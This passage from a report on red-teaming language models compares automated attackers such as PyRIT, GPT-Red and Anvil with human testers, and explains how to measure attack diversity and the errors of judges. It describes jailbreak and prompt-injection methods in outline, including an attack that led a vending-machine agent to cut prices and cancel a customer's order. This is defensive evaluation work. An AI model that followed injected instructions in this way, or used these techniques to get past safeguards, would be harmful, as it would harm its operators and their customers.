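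The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two additional models, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. A round of attacks written for Gemini 3 Pro could raise the success rate considerably, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The contest recorded only one result for each attack on a model. When Dziemian and colleagues retried successful attacks on the same models, many failed, but at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again.

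### When to stop

Testers can always write another attack, so they need a rule for when to stop. One option is to stop when new findings become rare. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the discovery rate, the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time. It counts only unique vulnerabilities so that 63 versions of one trick are not counted as 63 discoveries.

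A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, approximates the chance that a team's next success will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen only once by the total number of successes. If a team has 40 successes of ten kinds, and four of those kinds have appeared only once, the chance is about 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. The estimate assumes that the team keeps searching in the same way, so it does not cover what a different team might find.

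Findings can also change in kind as they become rarer. *ARES* (2026), which describes an automated system for finding and repairing weaknesses, reports that the discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3% in a second round on the repaired model. The remaining failures often involved ambiguous requests, where people could disagree about what counted as harmful. *ARES* argues that trying to remove all of them would make the model refuse too many legitimate requests. That is a reason to stop repairing, but the low rate applies only to attacks the second round could generate.

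Evaluators can also track how much effort each success takes. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers attacked three systems: GPT-5 mini, a version with additional training, and that version combined with a monitor that checked its outputs. The workers revised their attacks as they went, and bounties rewarded persistence against difficult targets. The success rate was 36.2% for the original model, 11.7% with the additional training, and 7.1% with the monitor as well. Workers made more attempts per task on average against the two better-defended systems, so they had not simply given up sooner.

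OpenAI reports a similar change from its work with UK AISI, which began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again, in a repeating cycle. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak that evaded all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation alerts. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have lost access before finding one.

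Many teams work to a fixed budget. Microsoft's red team spent two weeks on Phi-4 and found several risky behaviours, which led to more safety training, and the technical report still called for further red teaming. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, estimates that a fictional company's first exercise would take 143 person-days, not counting any fixes. Running the attacks takes only 55 of these, and the rest go on planning, analysis and reporting. Extra attempts within a round may therefore take little work compared with another round, although Ofcom expects later exercises to need fewer resources as a company gains experience.

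A fixed budget prevents a team from stopping as soon as the results look good, but it may run out while the team is still finding serious problems. Ofcom advises companies to set safety thresholds and be prepared to cancel a release. If a system fails its threshold when the budget runs out, the developer can delay the release or restrict the product rather than treat the end of testing as approval.

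### Quiet rounds and tired teams

An objection to all these rules is that the rounds never really end, and that a round with few new findings may only mean that the team is tired or out of ideas. One expert told Ofcom that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. A tired reviewer may miss both harmful outputs and opportunities for new attacks.

Automated attackers can get stuck in a narrow range of attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other for 12 rounds, and repeated the experiment three times. By the end, the attacker's attacks for the same goal were 37–39% less varied than before training, although part of the drop may reflect their greater length. Its success rate on the first attempt against the original defender rose from at most 4% to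 at least 58%, so a developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen a steadily improving attacker. If the defender then learned to stop the attacker's most common strategy, the next round could find few successful attacks even though other strategies still worked.

A team can also bring in people who search differently. Anthropic says that public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, produce many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtler problems that require deep technical knowledge.

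Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that the work will never be complete. They cite research showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They think the aim should be to raise the cost of a successful attack, ideally well above what the attacker would gain. They compare prompt injections to buffer overflows, memory errors that were a major security problem in the early 2000s and that engineers have since largely contained but not eliminated. By this standard, a round can be worthwhile even if the next one finds another weakness, as long as that weakness takes more work to find.

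This is a good answer to the complaint that rounds never end, but it does not solve the problem of a team running out of ideas. Such a team will take longer to break the system, which makes an attack seem to require more effort than it would for someone with a fresh approach. An attack can also become much easier after the first success. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that hand-written jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums, where other attackers can copy them with almost no effort. Developers therefore need to watch for new attacks between rounds and test their systems against them as they appear.

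## What does automated testing add, and what does it miss?

Suppose a team wants to test a system for 10 kinds of harm through 4 types of input (text, images, audio and uploaded files). It tries 20 attack strategies for each combination of harm and input, and makes 25 attempts with each strategy because outputs vary. The total is 10 × 4 × 20 × 25 = 20,000 runs. At two minutes per run, one person would need 667 hours, or almost 17 working weeks, and would have to start again whenever the developer changed the system. Making 299 attempts with each strategy, the number calculated above for a 1% failure rate, would raise the total to 239,200 runs.

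Software makes numbers like these practical. Newer tools also write the attacks, and some now beat human experts at tasks that people have set.

### PyRIT and its parts

In February 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), which began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts for its own red team. Microsoft said manual probing had become too slow for generative systems. Testers have to look for unfair, violent or inaccurate content as well as security failures. Outputs can vary because of the model or because the software around it calls different plugins. The systems also range from standalone chatbots to features inside existing products. Counterfit, Microsoft's existing automation tool for older machine learning systems, did not suit generative ones.

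PyRIT has five parts:

- The prompt source holds what the team wants to test, either as a fixed list of prompts or as templates that the software fills in with different harms.
- The attack strategy determines how PyRIT uses the prompts and whether it continues after the first reply.
- The target is the system under test, which may be a bare model or a finished application.
- The scorer labels each reply, using a trained classifier, a language model or a content filter.
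- The memory stores the exchanges so that testers can analyse them later.

A red team testing one of Microsoft's Copilot assistants chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. This saves time only if the scorer is reliable, because one that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would produce about 200 false findings in 20,000 runs.

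PyRIT supports two styles of attack. In single-turn testing, it sends a prompt and scores the reply. In multi-turn testing, it uses each score to write the next prompt in the conversation. Microsoft describes single-turn testing as faster and multi-turn testing as more realistic. Multi-turn testing can also expose weaknesses that no single prompt would. For example, a filter that checks each message separately may miss a harmful request that the attacker has split across several innocent-looking messages.

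A ten-message conversation counts as one attempt but gives the attacker ten chances. If each message had a 2% chance of success and earlier messages did nothing to help later ones, the attacker would still succeed in about 18% of conversations.

### From stored prompts to trained attackers

The simplest automated test replays stored prompts, so it covers only known attacks. A language model can add variety by writing new prompts, even without access to the target's responses. A more capable attacker uses each response to revise its next prompt. Developers can also train an attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks and adjusts the attacker to make them more likely. Training against one target can also help the attacker succeed against another.

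Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested several of these approaches on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. The static attacks applied six fixed transformations to each request, such as encoding the text. The persuasion attack reframed a request once, without feedback from the target. PAIR, an iterative attack, revised each prompt up to 12 times in eight parallel streams. TAP, a tree search, explored several versions of a prompt at once and dropped the least promising. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

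| Attack | Uses the target's replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static transformations | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | not run |
| TAP | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Part of the gap between static and adaptive attacks comes from how Franco counted attempts. Each static transformation counts as one attempt, but so does a whole PAIR or TAP search, and a PAIR search can include up to 96 prompts. Even if all 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 fell on different requests, though, the static attacks would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP. Most successful adaptive attacks needed only one or two revisions, so longer searches added little.

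Fable 5.1 was almost as vulnerable to persuasion as to TAP, although persuasion used no feedback. A team that ran only TAP would have found Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 about equally robust and missed the large difference in their vulnerability to persuasion. But Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so some of that difference may be due to a more persuasive attacker.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) separates the benefit of revising an attack from the benefit of trying again. The OpenAI team gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a defending model. The attacker either made independent attempts or saw the results of its earlier queries before writing the next. With the same number of queries, it succeeded on more tasks when it saw its earlier results, and this advantage tended to grow as the number of queries rose. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,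 with p measured from independent attempts, would therefore underestimate the chance that an attacker who revises will succeed.

### Automation in the Crucible challenges

The largest comparison of automated and manual attackers comes from Crucible, a public platform run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to extract hidden information from systems built on language models. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. They report success rates of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones.

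These figures are the shares of challenges that users eventually solved, but only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so persistence may explain much of automation's advantage. In one challenge, an automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have continued that long by hand.

Automation would also look better than it is if users had chosen it for easier challenges. Mulla and colleagues believe users chose it for harder ones, because nobody needs to write a program for a challenge they can solve in five minutes. Their results for each challenge allow a rough check. If manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges as automation users, at their own success rate on each, they would have solved about 48%, almost the same as their actual 47.6%. The automation users' mix was therefore about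 average in difficulty for manual users.

Two challenges that nobody solved by hand strongly affect this estimate. Without them, the gap would be narrower, with manual users solving about 54% of the mix and automation users about 72%.

Crucible users who automated may have been more skilled or determined than those who didn't. Persistence also partly determined which sessions counted as automated, since Mulla and colleagues labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most short sessions as manual. The Crucible data therefore show that users who automated solved more challenges, but not how much automation would have helped everyone else.

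Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise strategies and software explore variations on them. But in their data, users solved 63.1% of the challenges on which they combined manual and automated sessions, and 76.9% of those on which they used only automated sessions. This doesn't show that human involvement hurts, because users may have switched methods when they were struggling with a challenge, and those who used only automated sessions may have planned them carefully beforehand.

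### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacking model, through self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time by competing. Each exercise gives the defender an ordinary task, such as searching the web or writing code, and gives GPT-Red one place to plant an attack, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting the final one. Automatic checks reject attacks that alter anything a real attacker could not reach. Training rewards GPT-Red if the attack works, and rewards the defender for resisting it and finishing the task. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

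To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated scenarios from the public competition described above, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red teamers in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but it had practised extensively against earlier OpenAI models. Its special training does not explain the whole gap, because an ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts on the defender.

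The competition had also set in advance the attacker's goal and where the attack could be placed. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not always better than people, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss.

GPT-Red has also worked outside simulations. OpenAI tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

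OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come in the user's own message. But this rate measures the model's resistance to the attacker that helped train it. When Wallace and colleagues held back GPT-Red's strongest attacks from training, along with some datasets and the whole field of coding agents, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Gray Swan's indirect injections, described above, also succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol far more often than GPT-Red's direct ones.

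### Anvil

Anthropic announced its automated red teamer, Anvil, in November 2026. Anvil relies mainly on the general abilities of Anthropic's Claude models. It runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel, and each session revises its requests in response to the target's replies. Researchers can suggest starting strategies. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, describes comparisons with human testers in three areas.

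| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards: 8 questions, 3 versions of the filter | Equally severe jailbreak in 1 of 24 combinations | More severe jailbreak in the other 23 |
| Cybersecurity: 24 combinations of task and model | 11 reported successes in 22 combinations tried | 24 successes |
| Hidden reasoning: requests before the first serious leak | About 102,200 | 435 |

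Anvil was also faster than human testers. In one biology bug bounty, people worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions. Anvil found jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information in 24 to 48 hours.

The cybersecurity result depends on the definition of success. Anthropic rejected nine of the 11 successes the experts reported because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Counting only the other two is right for judging whether the target's own safeguards hold, but all 11 matter for judging what harm somebody could do, since a real attacker could also combine models.

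The third comparison gives a ratio of 235 (102,200 to 435), but this estimate is imprecise because each number is the count of requests up to a single first success, which varies a lot by chance. If every request within each side had the same independent chance of success, the data would be compatible with a true advantage anywhere from about 6 to 9,000 times. The breadth of Anvil's results is stronger evidence. Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first serious leak.

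Anvil also shows that replaying old attacks can make a fix look better than it is. As Anthropic improved its filters against leaks of hidden reasoning, the share of unchanging attacks that the filters missed fell almost 80-fold, from 31.5% to 0.4%. But Anvil, which could adapt its attacks, needed only about 3 to 3.5 times as many requests to get serious leaks in half of its sessions.

Its performance depends on the Claude model behind it, and stronger models generally break more targets. The attacking model also has to run without its usual safeguards. When Anthropic switched the safeguards on, they blocked 97% of red teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Outside attackers using Claude would face the same obstacle, but they have alternatives, such as the open models without safeguards that Franco ran on local hardware.

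Anvil usually outperformed people, but it did not find everything they found. Anthropic took samples of attacks from both sides and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. Both sides used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Some of this difference may be due to sampling, because a strategy that one side used rarely could be missing from its sample. Anvil's attacks scored higher on average for 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The strategies that only people found had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those only Anvil found.

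### Thousands of copies of one attack

An automated attacker is rewarded for successful attacks, so once it finds a trick that works, the reward does little to push it toward others. In Tava's experiment, described above, an attacker's attacks became less varied as it improved. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when developers train a defender on such an attacker's successes.

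He and colleagues ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. They then trained separate copies of the model on each attacker's injections and tested them on 40 other tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples of good behaviour. The table gives the success rate of whichever unfamiliar attack worked best.

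| Defending model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But the test used only 40 tasks, and most of the differences are small. The first row compares 19 broken tasks with 11, and the others differ by only one or two. PISmith's collection for Llama was also just 7% larger than RL-Hammer's, so the last two rows provide little evidence about the effect of size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the 40 tasks were known weak spots, because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen model.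 The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection of successful attacks need not make a better training set, but weak evidence that it makes a worse one.

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith applied the same few strategies to more tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their model could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, without changing the underlying attack. A defender trained on the results may learn to resist thousands of versions of one trick and remain vulnerable to others.

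Training can also make an agent less useful. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks with no attack present before training, but only 15–16% after imitation training on either collection. An agent can therefore have a low attack success rate partly because it completes fewer tasks.

### Counting distinct weaknesses

To find out whether a collection contains new attacks or new wordings, He and colleagues sort attacks by how they work:

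1. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details of the task such as names and account numbers.
2. Another model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. An algorithm called dictionary learning looks for a small set of shared components that can reproduce all the vectors, using only a few components for each.
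4. A language model names the components, and the software merges those that are nearly identical.

In the third step, X contains the vectors, D the components and Γ the amount of each component in each vector. The algorithm minimises:

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term is the error in reproducing the vectors. The second penalises the size and number of the weights, so a larger α makes each description use fewer components. An attack that combines two tricks can count towards both instead of having to go into a single group.

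A language model then grades how well the known components explain a new attack. The grade, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, should be close to 1 for a reworded attack and close to 0 for a new strategy. He and colleagues used this score to test whether each collection gradually covered more of the strategies in a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine intervals.

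PIPETTE, their own system, gives the attacker a bonus of 1 minus the score for each successful attack, so repeating a known strategy earns almost no bonus. Its collection scored about 0.60 on the same unfamiliar attacks. Zorz reports that ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that revised their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. PIPETTE also changes how the defender trains, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from more varied attacks.

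Training attackers against many defenders can also encourage variety. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained later attackers against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack would work on all of them.

A team without such tools can sort its successes by hand and calculate an effective number of strategies:

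1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²)

Here s₁ to sₘ are the shares of successes that use each of m strategies. Suppose one team has 1,000 successes, with 940 using one strategy and 30, 20 and 10 using three others. Its effective number of strategies is 1.1. A team with 80 successes spread evenly over eight strategies has an effective number of 8. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity. The effective number doesn't account for how dangerous each strategy is, so one that appears only once may still be the most serious finding.

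The count also depends on how finely the team divides its categories. One practical rule is to count two attacks as the same weakness if a single general fix stops both. By that rule, all the courier prompts in the shop chatbot example above count as one weakness.

### What people still have to decide

People decided in advance what these tools would test. They chose Anvil's eight biology questions and set the goals in GPT-Red's scenarios. A tool can search thoroughly within such limits and still miss a serious harm outside them. For this reason, Microsoft presents PyRIT as an addition to manual red teaming. PyRIT points testers to areas of possible risk, but people often have to probe by hand to find the blind spots, and a security professional stays in charge of the strategy.

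In their account of Microsoft's red teaming, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a language model could suggest harms that testers had overlooked, but that people would still have to decide how much each one matters, which depends on who will use the product and what could happen to them. They add that judging some outputs takes knowledge of a subject or culture, or a sense of how a distressed user might take a reply.

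The 2024 DEF CON exercise, which required statistical proof of each finding, suggests one way to divide the work. People can propose a failure and explain why it would matter in a particular setting, and software can run the hundreds of attempts that establish how often it happens.

Anvil's results suggest a similar division of work for attack strategies. People found 18 that Anvil did not, but Anvil was usually better at carrying out the strategies both found. Since Anvil accepts starting strategies, a team could give it the 18 and see how far it can develop them. Similarly, software could easily do the 2,000 runs needed to add an eleventh harm to the test at the start of this section, but somebody would have to think of the harm first.

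## Who decides that an attack succeeded, and how much do errors matter?

A test with 20,000 runs needs 20,000 verdicts, and its success rate can be no more accurate than the judge that gives them. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a definition of success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) counted partial answers as harmful, and also instructions that would not have worked, as long as the response was an attempt to comply. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) required a complete answer. The same output can therefore be a success in one study and a failure in another, even if neither judge makes a mistake.

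### Five kinds of judge

Other kinds of judge are usually checked against human judges, who are expensive and do not always agree. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used 400 responses that three people had each labelled as failed, partial or successful. Their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Keyword rules are the cheapest way to judge whether an attack succeeded. Many early jailbreak studies counted any response as a success unless it opened with a known refusal phrase. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) give the example of a model asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents about the danger, but because it used none of the listed phrases, the rule counted the response as a successful jailbreak.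 In their tests, such a rule also counted every incoherent response as a success.

Classifiers are models trained to sort text into categories. Content-moderation classifiers estimate whether a text is harmful, not whether it fulfils the request. A reply can be insulting without answering the request, or give a dangerous answer in polite language. The HarmBench benchmark therefore has its own classifier, trained to recognise whether a response carries out a specific harmful behaviour.

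Language-model judges can apply a definition written in ordinary words, but they make mistakes. In another of Davis and colleagues' examples, someone asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices. The model explained how to investigate a hacked wallet, and the judge counted the attack as successful. Some judges break the decision into steps. StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each.

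Mu compared six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. JADES did best on both, wrongly counting 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set and 3.9% in the other as successes. StrongREJECT came second. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. On the second set, more than a third of the attacks it counted as successes had failed.

For agents, testers can often check what happened instead of what the agent wrote. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attached such a check to each of 3,876 attack tasks. After the run, the check inspects the simulated environment to see, for example, whether a forbidden payment went through or private data reached the attacker's account. This avoids false alarms from agents that only talk about doing harm. It also catches agents that do something harmful and then refuse,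 which happened frequently with two of the agent frameworks they tested. However, someone has to write a check for each task, and the check will miss any harm that person did not anticipate. Checking the environment also doesn't help when the harm is the text itself.

The choice of judge can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of attack. Davis and colleagues ran one attack, I-GCG, with three small language models as judges, all given the same judging instructions. The reported success rate was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so part of the gap may come from differences in the attacks themselves.

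The same judging instructions can also produce conflicting results. Huang and colleagues found that StrongREJECT caught only 25.7% of the real successes in the second of Mu's datasets, and they blamed its abstract criteria. Mu later ran StrongREJECT on the same data, using a model altered so that it would not refuse to read harmful text, and ranked it second of six. A published judge's performance therefore seems to depend heavily on the model that runs it.

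### From judge errors to a measured rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that a judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it flags by mistake. Let α be the true success rate in a test with one attempt per goal (it has nothing to do with the α in SABER). Real successes make up a share α of the outputs, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives:

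Expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose that 34 of 1,000 outputs are real successes, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. It flags about 31 of the 34 successes and 19 of the 966 failures, so the measured success rate is 5% instead of 3.4%. Almost 40% of the flags are mistakes, even with an FPR of 2%, because there are about 28 times as many failures as successes.

Rare successes are the hardest to measure because false positives can outnumber them. Mu's results imply that JADES had a true positive rate of about 92% and a false positive rate of 3.9% on the second dataset. If an attack succeeded in 1% of attempts, a judge with those rates would flag 4.8% of attempts as successes, and about four in five of those flags would be wrong.

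A judge's overall accuracy does not determine how far off its reported success rates will be. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs of both, yet it reports an expected success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge underestimates the first system's rate because it misses more successes than it wrongly counts, and overestimates the second's because it wrongly counts more than it misses.

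In practice, judges' error rates also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one rule-based and one based on GPT-4, often misclassified a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made the same mistake with other models.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

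*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For a measured rate of 5%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the method gives (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%.

Testers have to estimate the TPR and FPR by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. When the measured rate is close to the FPR, a small error in the FPR has a large effect on the corrected rate. Suppose the 2% FPR comes from 100 failed attempts, two of which the judge flagged as successes. The 95% interval then runs from 0.55% to 7.0%, as calculated earlier for two successes in 100. An FPR of 0.55% would make the corrected rate 5.0%, and any FPR above 5% would make it negative, which is impossible.

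Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. With 10,000 test outputs, 100 human-labelled successes and 100 human-labelled failures, the standard error in this example is 1.6 percentage points. Uncertainty about the false positive rate accounts for 97% of the variance, so running more attacks would barely help. Labelling 1,000 failures instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to 0.6 points.

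The correction also becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close, because the formula divides by their difference. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the TPR is higher. If the two are equal, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about α. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that the variance grows with 1 ÷ (TPR − FPR)². With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, the same uncertainty in the measured rate produces a standard error 4.4 times as large as in the example above.

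More labels do not help if they come from a system other than the one being evaluated. Fiedler tested judges on two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the difference between one judge's true positive rate and false positive rate was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in favour of the worse model.

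Testers can avoid relying on an estimated FPR by having people recheck every apparent success. In the example with 1,000 outputs, they would read the 50 flagged ones and confirm about 31, a rate of 3.1%. This rate leaves out the three successes that the judge missed, but dividing it by the TPR of 90% corrects for them and gives 3.4% again.

Rechecking can change the result dramatically. Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The attacks included GCG, which adds optimised strings to prompts, and Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. People judged only 1,437 of the outputs, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper gives this share as 78%, but its percentages for harmful and harmless outputs are swapped.)

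Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these outputs. The test was unusually hard because one judge had already flagged every output, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The result is good evidence that a second automated judge is a poor way to confirm the first one's findings, but not that judges are this unreliable on ordinary test results.

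### False alarms under repetition

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs, and its errors are independent. If a system produces only safe outputs and each prompt is attempted 100 times, the judge will flag at least one output for 63% of prompts. The measured ASR@100 will therefore be 63%, the same as if each attempt had a real 1% chance of success and the judge made no errors.

Keeping this figure below 5% would require a judge with an FPR of at most 0.05%. With 10,000 attempts per prompt, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 195,000 safe outputs. No judge in Mu's comparison came close to either rate.

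The correction formula increases the error if testers apply it to ASR@100 using error rates for single outputs. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, it would raise the 63% to 70%, although the true rate is zero. The relevant FPR for ASR@100 is the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts, which is 63%. Rechecking the flagged outputs is simpler. With 100 safe prompts and 100 attempts each, testers would read about 100 outputs instead of 10,000.

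An attack that makes many attempts can thus look strong because it gives the judge many chances to be wrong. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people had confirmed.

A success that appears only after many failures is especially suspect. If the false positive rate is 1%, a safe prompt will be flagged once in 100 attempts on average. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics, where human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The more attempts a model had needed to get an answer accepted, the more likely the answer was to be wrong.

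However, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that false positives often affected success rates less with 50 samples per prompt than with one. Most successful runs contained several harmful outputs, so a run could still count as a success if one of them was a false alarm. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 71% with five flags and 92% with ten.

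Automated attackers can also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. If the judge's verdict is the attacker's reward, an output that only looks harmful receives the same reward as a harmful one. Schwinn and colleagues found that optimising several attacks did not consistently make their outputs more harmful. Using a judge to guide the search but people to score the results removes much of the incentive to mislead the scorer.

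### When mistakes recur

The 63% figure is calculated as if a judge's mistakes were independent, but they tend to cluster. A model may respond to one request with the same kind of harmless general advice every time, and a judge that mistakes this advice for a real answer once will probably do so again. The table shows three ways a judge could wrongly flag 1% of safe outputs.

| Pattern of false alarms | Safe prompts flagged, 1 attempt | Safe prompts flagged, 100 attempts |
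|---|---|---|
| 1% of outputs for every prompt | 1% | 63% |
| 10% of outputs for one prompt in ten | 1% | 10% |
| Every output for one prompt in 100 | 1% | 1% |

Clustered mistakes inflate ASR@100 less than independent ones, but they are harder to notice. In the last row, the safe prompt looks like a jailbreak that works every time. When mistakes cluster this way, several flags for the same prompt are much weaker evidence than in the calculation that assumes independent flags.

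Asking the same judge again does not solve this problem, because averaging repeated verdicts reduces the judge's random variation but leaves its bias unchanged (*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, 2026). In that paper's tests, going from one evaluation to 16 raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 agent runs eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. This shows that the verdicts were repeatable, but only a comparison with human labels could show whether they were correct.

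Different judges often make the same mistakes too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on 1,000 text-classification items and found it equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Schwinn and colleagues also found requests on which safety judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. In the test of Claude models described above, Franco required four of five judges to agree. That rule would filter out one judge's random errors but not errors that most of the panel shared.

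### The Qualcomm study

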